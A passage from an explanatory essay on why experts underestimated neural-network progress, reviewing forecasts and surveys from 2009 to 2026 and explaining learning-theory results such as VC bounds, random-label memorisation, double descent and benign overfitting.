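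Gwern argues that small scale also affected which methods attracted researchers. When data are scarce and computers are slow, a researcher can always do better by building in knowledge of the problem. A general method has to learn that knowledge from examples, so it performs worse at first and loses researchers and funding, which keeps its results poor. Its supporters can say that future computers will make it work, but given its record this sounds like wishful thinking. Meanwhile, computers keep getting cheaper, until one graphics card is enough to set records and nobody can ignore the results. On this account, the breakthrough looked sudden only because the method had been neglected for so long. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known the right techniques from the start, programs would have improved gradually from the 1980s.

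This account fits speech recognition well, where researchers had tried small networks some twenty years earlier, gained little and moved on. It fits LeCun's cheque reader less well. Banks relied on the reader for years, yet few vision researchers followed LeCun, so a practical success was not enough to end the neglect of neural networks.

Gwern says he is usually willing to trust a graph of a trend, but he cannot remember any graph of neural network performance from those years, and he asks which one he should have believed. A table like the one above would have shown the trend. To make it, someone would have had to train an unpopular method on datasets of several sizes to see how quickly it improved, and a researcher who wanted the lowest error on that year's benchmark had little reason to do that.

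### Treating theory as a limit

The learning theorist Belkin had thought such progress impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. In the same comment on Aaronson's 2023 post, he wrote that this was because he and his colleagues had vastly overestimated how well they understood statistical learning, and had also overestimated the complexity of the human brain.

A theorem about learning typically guarantees a low error under certain conditions. A network that does not meet those conditions has no such guarantee, but it may still work. Researchers who knew that no theorem covered large networks could easily mistake the lack of a guarantee for proof that these networks would fail.

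Something similar had happened after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. The proofs covered only simple networks, but funding for all neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing as a result, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites in his history of AI forecasting.

Theory hardly features in the recorded forecasts, however. Karpathy based his forecast on looking through photographs. Aaronson, though a theorist, says that in 2009 he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI. Theory therefore better explains why machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines than why people expected slow progress. LeCun was already complaining in 2007 about colleagues who insisted on convexity, so there is evidence from the time that theory influenced the choice of method.

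### Professing ignorance and expecting no change

In 2009 Aaronson said that human-level AI might take a few thousand years, which he thought was an admission of ignorance. He still thinks he was partly right, because no trend could be reliably extended to a date. His mistake, he writes, was to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted little change. He adds that most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

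A vision researcher in 2010 could have been overconfident without making a forecast. One who said that nobody could know whether neural networks or support vector machines would be ahead in five years, but put every student on support vector machines, was acting as if the answer were certain. A researcher who really had no idea should perhaps have put one student in five on networks.

The diagnosis fits Aaronson, who applied it to himself. It doesn't fit the 50 people at the 2006 Dartmouth conference who said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, because "never" is a confident answer. It also doesn't fit Karpathy, who gave a figure and explained how he might be wrong.

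Aaronson's lesson is also hard to apply. Things rarely stay the same for decades, but most of the specific changes someone could name never happen, and the lesson gives no way to identify the ones that will. Aaronson accepts this, writing that anyone who names a specific upheaval can expect ridicule and that his own wisest course might be to stop making predictions.

### The memory of failed promises

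In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing ever better machines in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to around 1994. Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI in the next few decades, partly because they had learned from these failures. In 1984, during a new boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against raising expectations again, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow.

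Surveys also suggest that experts had become more doubtful about human-level AI. In 1972, 42% of 67 British and American computer scientists thought that intelligence at the adult human level was more than 50 years away. In a 2006 survey at Dartmouth, 81% chose more than 50 years or never. The surveys asked different people different questions, so only the direction of the change means much.

The old failures also come up in some of the recorded cases. Aaronson cited the story of the summer project on computer vision, and the audience that laughed in 2012 at a near-term forecast for Go had just heard about the failed forecasts for chess.

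Researchers may even have been embarrassed by a prediction that none of them had made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations.

Caution about the early programs was justified. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised them in a 1965 report, which Muehlhauser expected to find unconvincing but judged largely correct. But those programs mostly followed rules or searched through possibilities, so their failure was weak evidence about programs that learn from a million examples.

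This explanation applies only to long-range forecasts about machines as intelligent as people. Someone estimating next year's error rate on a set of photographs had no reason to worry about what Simon had said in 1957.

### Specialists and their own methods

People who work on a method know how fast it is improving, and they naturally expect the whole field to improve at that speed. Karpathy based his forecast on the best program of 2011, and Coulom did much the same for Go. Their predictions were reasonable for the methods they knew. The teams that kept using hand-designed features in the 2012 ImageNet contest made little or no visible progress, as a specialist would have expected.

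But neural network specialists also extrapolated from their own method, and they were right. Looking only at one's own method leads to a bad forecast when another method is about to overtake it. If this were the main cause of the errors, forecasts should have become much better after 2012, when most leading researchers worked on neural networks. The later surveys show whether this happened.

### Could anyone have known?

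Belkin does not think anyone in 2010 could have foreseen such progress from the methods that existed then, or from variations on them. Aaronson says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict it. In a footnote to *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention that some people think ignoring neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s may have been prudent, given the evidence available.

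The opposing view is that hardware trends and published results were enough to predict the breakthrough. By February 2012 anyone could have read about the results of deep networks on telephone speech, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Graphics cards had made training much faster, and ImageNet offered more than a million labelled photographs. A reader who knew these facts could have given networks a good chance in the next ImageNet contest without any theory, just by supposing that a method that worked on small photographs might work on larger ones. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton acted on that supposition and won the contest.

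These views conflict less than they seem to. Belkin and Aaronson were discussing what people could have known in 2010 about programs like ChatGPT. Most of those results did not exist then, and nothing published by early 2012 pointed clearly to chatbots. A good forecast of progress in image recognition was possible about a year before AlexNet, but probably not much earlier.

Hardware trends alone would not have shown when the breakthrough would come. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at a charitable funder, published a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. She estimated how fast the compute available for training was growing, made five guesses at how much AGI would need, some of them based on the brain, and calculated when enough would be available. Her answer centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With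 Bio Anchors?* concludes that she was right to expect progress to come from more compute, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. That gap is measured against newer forecasts, since people do not agree that AGI exists. Still, if a careful calculation can be off by twenty years, someone using the same approach in 2000 could hardly have told whether neural networks would become the dominant method in 2012 or 2030.

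Forecasters also have to know what the extra compute will achieve. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that the forecasters overestimated growth in compute but underestimated progress on benchmarks.

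### Whether forecasts improved after 2012

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when programs would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay. Alexander graded their median answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Roughly as many milestones had come early as late, and the researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

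The survey's forecasts were less accurate than this suggests. Rethink Priorities gave them a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers' errors also cancelled out in the total. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, points out that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

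Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. The respondents did not expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take another four to ten years. Deciding whether a milestone has been met takes judgement, and Alexander's own tables are inconsistent on whether programs could already transcribe speech as well as people.

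Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds sensible and then work out the date. If "hard, but not impossible" always feels like six years, a researcher asked in 2016 will say 2022, and one asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the milestone then falls in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though both researchers reasoned in the same way. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if researchers kept the same date, and the six years expected if they kept the same delay.

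The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138. The two answers were 77 years apart, so the respondents probably had no settled view.

The median date for every task has since moved earlier, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that it fell to 2042 in December 2024, while the date for every occupation was still 2098. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the December survey replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. We don't know whether 2042 is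 right, but three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late.

These surveys sampled people who published at the main machine learning conferences, where neural networks were by then the dominant method. The respondents still underestimated neural networks, so attachment to a rival method cannot fully explain the errors of 2012.

A forecasting contest with precise questions gave a similar result. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters, including people with strong records, to predict scores on two tests for language models. One was MATH, a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program solved about 7% of them, and the test's creators had written that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". The forecasters predicted 13% by June 2022 and considered anything above 20% extremely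 unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On the other test, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had, although he thinks he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues.

A reader commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* suggested that the forecasts for the MATH benchmark were so wrong because the results available in 2021 came from models that did not write out their reasoning before answering. New techniques then changed the rate of progress, as they had in 2012, and forecasters could not have predicted this by extending the existing curve.

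But people can learn from a mistake like this. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following summer, and both results landed near the middle of his ranges. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) found that experts in general had done well this time. Another success came in a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, who forecast the state of the art at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

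| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so they were not a typical group. But those who gave later dates predicted the next year's benchmark scores about equally well.

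Broader panels have continued to guess too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best program to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute says the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

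In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again, this time about the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, double the record when the survey began three weeks earlier.

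In the autumn of 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that researchers had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, had expected even slower progress. His best example is mathematics. In December 2024 the median researcher thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

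He traces his own errors to two habits. He placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the fast trend continued. He also read scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling that might happen again. Similarly, someone who looked only at which method was ahead in the invented example at the start would have missed how fast B was improving.

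### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Experts have sometimes predicted progress too early. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. It also marks as misses Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and forecasts by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about how much code AI would write and when it would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts it had settled, the only one that came true predicted a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often people in AI are right.

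Progress can also be fast and still fall short of a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described in detail how AI might become superhuman within about three years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Even so, Todd thinks the scenario was one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. He found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have produced good predictions.

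Many of the forecasts that predicted progress too early were about jobs and products, while those that predicted it too late were mostly about test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor explain how this can happen. People outside a profession tend to see only the visible part of the work, but a radiologist does more than label scans. Products also meet many unusual situations that benchmarks don't include. A wrong film recommendation does little harm, but one bad mistake by a driverless car can kill someone. Researchers kept announcing that such cars were imminent, and in 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor said they were still waiting for them. Companies have since begun selling driverless rides in some cities, so the forecasters were right that it could be done but wrong about when. Revenue is an exception to the pattern, since even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey guessed only half the true figure.

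Narayanan and Kapoor connect these errors to 2012. Neural network researchers had heard for decades that their method could not work, and then it did. When outsiders now tell them that no program can predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, they tend to assume these sceptics will be wrong too. But the earlier sceptics were wrong about recognising images and speech, where the image or recording already contains the answer. Whether someone will commit a crime depends on things that have not happened yet. On such questions, complicated programs have barely beaten simple statistical formulas.

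The same essay says that the idea of reaching AGI by running existing kinds of networks on more hardware had lost touch with reality. ChatGPT appeared within months, and over the following years larger networks brought much more progress than the essay would have led readers to expect. The limits of crime prediction turned out to be poor evidence about language models, just as the sceptics' record in 2012 is poor evidence about whether a program can predict crime.

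## What learning theory said about large networks, and the experiments that contradicted it

Mikhail Belkin's pessimism in 2010 was based on learning theory, which describes when low error on training examples guarantees low error on new ones. The theory gave no such guarantee for large networks.

### The classical account

Suppose someone measures ten points along a smooth curve, with a small error in each measurement, and fits a polynomial to them. A straight line misses the bend in the curve however many points there are. A degree-nine polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass through all ten points, but it reproduces the measurement errors and may swing wildly between the points. Ten new measurements would give a very different polynomial.

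Statisticians say that the straight line has high bias and the polynomial has high variance. The expected squared error on a new example, averaged over possible training sets, equals bias² + variance + noise. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth, variance measures how much predictions scatter from one training set to another, and noise is the part that no method can remove. A more flexible model usually has less bias and more variance, so test error should fall and then rise as models grow, forming a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's warning that a model which makes no mistakes on its training examples will usually do badly on new ones.

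Statistical learning theory formalizes this worry. It assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. If someone fixed a classifier before seeing any data, its training error would be a fair estimate of its true error, as in an opinion poll. But training picks a classifier because its training error is low, so that error tends to underestimate the true error. Similarly, if 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 63% chance that someone gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss.

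The remedy is a guarantee that covers every available classifier at once, called uniform convergence. With M classifiers and n examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every classifier's training error is within √(ln(40M)/(2n)) of its true error. For 10,000 examples, this margin is 2.3 percentage points with a thousand classifiers and 3.0 with a million.

A network's weights can vary continuously, so M is infinite, and Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced it with a measure of flexibility. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line produces, so lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. *Benign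 interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

A standard bound then has the form

test error ≤ training error + a term of order √(d/n),

where d is the VC dimension or a similar measure of capacity. Researchers drew two practical rules from such results. They could keep the model small, or they could use a large one with regularisation, which means any device that limits complexity at some cost in fit, such as a penalty on large weights.

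### AlexNet's numbers

A network's VC dimension is usually at least of the order of its number of weights. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 1.28 million training images, so √(d/n) is about √(60/1.28) = 6.8. If we take the unknown constant in the bound to be 1, the upper limit on the gap between AlexNet's test error and training error is about 680 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so this limit is uninformative. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 6 billion labelled images. The VC dimension strictly applies to problems with two classes, but the versions for many classes are also uninformative here.

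In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made a simpler argument. Each label supplied 10 bits, so the training set supplied only about a fifth of a bit per parameter, which they considered too little to prevent considerable overfitting.

An upper bound of 680% on the error rate is true, but it gives no reason to expect a high error rate, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a class of classifiers must have limited capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A class with too much capacity for such a guarantee may still do well on the sources it suits, possibly including photographs.

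Evidence for this existed long before AlexNet. LeCun's 1989 digit reader had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The same calculation gives a term of 116 percentage points for this network, yet it classified 95% of the test digits correctly.

### Training on random labels

The classical account could still hold if a network's real capacity was much smaller than its number of parameters suggested. Gradient descent might reach only fairly simple functions, or weight decay and dropout might limit what the network could fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested these ideas by training networks on random labels.

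"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten categories chosen at random. One photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck and another a ship. The new labels had no relation to the images, so a network could get them right only by memorising them. The researchers used the same networks and training settings as for the true labels and switched off explicit regularisation.

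| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

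The networks memorised almost every random label, and on new images they did no better than chance (10%). Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. The networks even fitted random labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When the group randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the full set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

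On ImageNet, a larger network, Inception v3, learned 95.2% of 1.28 million labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Its accuracy on new images was 0.1%.

Zhang's group also proved that a network with one hidden layer can memorise n examples, each described by d numbers, using only 2n + d weights. The network first assigns each image a different position on a line. It has one rectified unit per image, which switches on just before that image's position. The first image activates only the first unit, whose weight can be set to give the right output. The second image activates the first two units, and the second unit's weight is set to correct the remaining error, and so on along the line. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the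 tested networks.

### What happened without regularisation

The group then trained the networks on the true labels, with and without explicit regularisation. On CIFAR-10, removing random cropping and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%, and the small AlexNet's from 81.2% to 76.1%. Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, Inception v3 still learned 91% of the random ImageNet labels, although the small AlexNet failed to learn random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

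Zhang's group concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The conclusion is convincing for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet. Without regularisation, Inception v3 classified 99.5% of the training images correctly and 59.8% of the test images. With it, the figures were 92.2% and 77.8%, which narrowed the gap from 40 points to 14. An accuracy of 59.8% is still about 600 times better than chance, so the unregularised network had learned a great deal about photographs. But Krizhevsky's team was right that a network of this kind overfits ImageNet badly without regularisation. Altering the training images accounted for most of the improvement, since it raised test accuracy to 73.0% without the other forms of regularisation.

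### Which explanations the experiment rules out

The two runs used the same images, training method, network size and convolutional layout, and differed only in the labels. The shared factors therefore cannot by themselves explain why one network generalised and the other did not.

It therefore also excludes any bound that depends only on these things, including bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a class of functions can match random labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A class that fits random labels perfectly scores about 1, so the resulting bound guarantees nothing. A third approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained model could change if one training example were replaced. Its standard form takes the worst case over all labels, so it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones.

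Gradient descent reached functions that matched random labels, so it is not limited to simple functions either. Training was easy with both real and random labels, so ease of training cannot explain generalisation. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), adds that proving training converges may therefore reveal nothing about generalisation.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels. For instance, a network trained on true labels might end up with smaller weights or separate the classes by a wider margin.

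Noisy data pose a further problem for the classical approach. If a fifth of all labels are wrong at random, no classifier can predict which ones, so every classifier will have an error of at least 20% on new examples. A classifier that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so the gap between its two error rates is at least 20 points however much data there is. No one can prove that this gap shrinks to zero, even though the classifier might be close to the best possible.

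Methods other than deep networks can also fit the training data exactly and still predict new data well. Zhang's group fitted the MNIST training labels exactly with a kernel method, a relative of the support vector machine, and got 1.2% of the test digits wrong. Adding regularisation did not reduce the error.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U-shaped curve was only the first half of a longer curve. They trained a simple model on 10,000 MNIST digits, keeping its random features fixed and adjusting only the weights that combined them. Test error fell and then rose with the number of features, as the textbooks predicted. At 10,000 features, which they called the interpolation threshold, the model could first fit every training example, but on test data it was no better than guessing. With still more features, test error fell again, to below the lowest point of the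 U. They called this pattern double descent.

At the threshold, typically only one set of weights fits all the examples, and those weights may have to be enormous to fit the noise in the data. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets fit, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest weights. When Belkin's group fitted ten points on a line, their measure of weight size fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes the same effect in polynomials, where one of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every point and still follows the true curve closely.

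Belkin's group also reported double descent in a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or one per example for each of the ten outputs. This result is weaker than it looked. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that the group set the starting weights differently for small and large networks, and that test error began its second fall exactly where the method changed. But the same paper found double descent on CIFAR-10 when the starting weights were set the same way for all network sizes.

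Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, extended the finding to modern networks. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) showed it in convolutional networks and transformers, and also over the course of training, where test error could fall, rise and fall again. They measured a training procedure by the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and expected higher test error when this was close to the number it was trained on. More data could therefore make a network worse. A network that can fit at most 40,000 examples has capacity to spare when trained on 10,000, but is at its limit when trained on 40,000. The journal version of *Deep Double Descent* reports cases where even quadrupling the data hurt performance.

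Wrong labels make the peak much higher, because a model near the threshold can fit them only by distorting the function it learns. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels randomised. As that share rose, the peak grew higher and moved towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives the effect mathematically. The term that becomes very large at the threshold is multiplied by the amount of noise, and suitable regularisation limits its growth.

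Researchers who use clean labels and regularisation may therefore never see a peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

Double descent is also a poor description of AlexNet. Belkin's group estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters, one for each of the 1,000 outputs on each of about a million images, which would put AlexNet on the classical side of the threshold. That estimate is too high for getting only the labels right, because a classifier can do that by giving the correct category the highest score, without matching all 1,000 outputs exactly. Inception v3 memorised most of the random labels with roughly 25 million parameters. Still, AlexNet relied on regularisation to control overfitting, as the classical account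 recommends.

Several researchers deny that double descent contradicts the classical account. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity of a network's predictions on new examples instead of counting its parameters. By this measure, larger networks were not necessarily more complex, so they could improve without contradicting the classical U-shaped relation between complexity and test error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error can fall while variance rises if bias falls faster, so a test of the trade-off has to measure both.

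Double descent was not entirely new. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to papers published from 1989 onwards, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it in a linear model. These findings weaken the claim that deep networks need a new kind of statistics, but they also confirm that the number of parameters alone is a bad guide to overfitting.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

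*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. The paper studies linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. When there are more features than examples, it uses the smallest weights that fit every example exactly, which are the weights gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

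Suppose 100 examples each have one important feature, with variance 1, and 10,000 minor features that have no bearing on the answer, each with variance 0.001. Every example has its own combination of minor features, so small weights on them can fit that example's noise. A new example has a different combination, so the effects of those weights mostly cancel out. The important feature keeps about 100/(100 + 10) = 91% of its correct weight, where 10 is the total variance of the minor features. Fitting all the noise increases the squared error on new examples by only about 2% of the noise variance.

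This result depends on the numbers. If each minor feature had a variance of 0.1, their variances would total 1,000, and the important feature would keep only 100/1,100 = 9% of its weight, because the minor features would absorb the real pattern along with the noise. With only 100 minor features, the model would be at the interpolation threshold, and noise would dominate its predictions.

Bartlett and colleagues stated the conditions in general. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the data in different directions, from largest to smallest, let k be the number of important directions, and let n be the number of examples. Fitting the noise then adds an error of σ²(k/n + n/R), up to constant factors, where σ² is the noise variance and R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², summed over the unimportant directions. R equals the number of unimportant directions if their variances are equal, and is smaller if a few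 of them dominate. In the example k is 1 and R is 10,000, so the added error is σ²(1/100 + 100/10,000), or 2% of σ². Overfitting is benign if there are far fewer important directions than examples, far more unimportant directions than examples, with similar variances, and a total variance that is small compared with nλ₁.

These conditions are demanding. If the data have infinitely many directions and the variances shrink as a power of i, possibly with a logarithmic factor, they must shrink almost exactly like 1/i. If the number of directions is large but finite, the variances can shrink at a much wider range of rates.

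The theorem proves that a model can fit noise without ruining its predictions, contrary to what the textbook rule suggested. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so the theorem does not prove that they meet its conditions. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that whether fitting noise ruins predictions can depend on how one measures the size of the weights and on the distribution of the data.

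### The limits of uniform convergence

After Zhang's experiment, many theorists hoped to save uniform convergence by applying it only to the networks that training produces. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that this could fail no matter how narrowly theorists restricted the set of networks. They also found in experiments that several published error bounds grew as they added training data, even though the networks' actual test error fell.

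Their argument works even for a linear classifier, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows. Each of 100 training examples has one feature equal to its label, +1 or −1, and a million tiny random features whose squares add up to about 200. Training takes one step of gradient descent from zero, which makes each weight proportional to the sum of feature times label over the examples. The classifier then gives a new example a score of about 100 in favour of the correct label, and the random features change this by only about 2 in either direction, so the test error is practically zero.

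If we reverse the sign of every random feature in the training set, we get a set that was just as likely to be drawn as the original. On each reversed example, the label feature contributes 100 in favour of the correct label and the random features contribute 200 against it, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. A uniform guarantee has to hold for this classifier on the reversed set too, where the measured error is 100% and the true error is about zero. The guarantee's margin must therefore be about 100 percentage points, which makes it useless. Excluding other classifiers doesn't help, because training produces this one from ordinary data.

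The result shows that a method can generalise almost perfectly even when no direct uniform bound can prove that it does. It does not show that real networks trained on photographs behave this way, or rule out other kinds of proof. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied with "In defense of uniform convergence", which is cited in Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). They proposed applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained model and then bounding the difference between the two.

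### Whether older theory already had the answer

Some theorists object that nobody should have judged networks by their number of parameters. Peter Bartlett, later one of the researchers behind the benign overfitting theorem, published a paper in 1998 whose title includes the claim that "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". His bound on the test error of a network with one hidden layer does not depend on the number of hidden units. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A, the test error is at most an error measured on the training set plus roughly A³√(ln d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples.

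That training measure also counts correct answers that are too close to the boundary. Users of support vector machines already accepted this idea, known as a margin. With a Gaussian kernel, these machines work in a space of infinitely many dimensions, and their users relied on a wide margin to prevent overfitting. So they had no good reason to reject a neural network just because it had more parameters than training examples.

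The objection is therefore right about what the theory said. Anyone who thought it forbade large networks had overlooked a well-known result. But Bartlett's bound did not give useful figures for real networks either. With 60,000 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, the extra term is about 8 percentage points if A is 2 and more than 1,000 points if A is 10. A unit with 784 incoming weights of 0.05 each requires an A of at least 39.

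The bound also assumed sigmoid units, whose output never exceeds 1, and Zhang and colleagues note that it does not apply to networks of rectified units like AlexNet. Later theorists extended it to other measures of weight size, but *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) still describes such bounds as vacuous at practical scale. Belkin's group also notes that the theory of margins covers only classification and did not predict the second fall in test error.

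Small weights do not reliably indicate good generalisation. When Zhang's group filtered the MNIST digits before fitting them exactly with a kernel method, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

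## Proposed explanations of why large networks generalise

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways, and some of these parameter settings are useless on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, deliberately found such settings by training small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. They could also make a larger network classify every training image correctly and 10,000 test images incorrectly. Ordinary training rarely produces such settings. Size alone does not prevent them, since the same networks can memorise random labels, so something else must favour the settings that work on new data. Researchers' proposals include the training method, the architecture and the shape of the error landscape.

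### The bias of gradient descent

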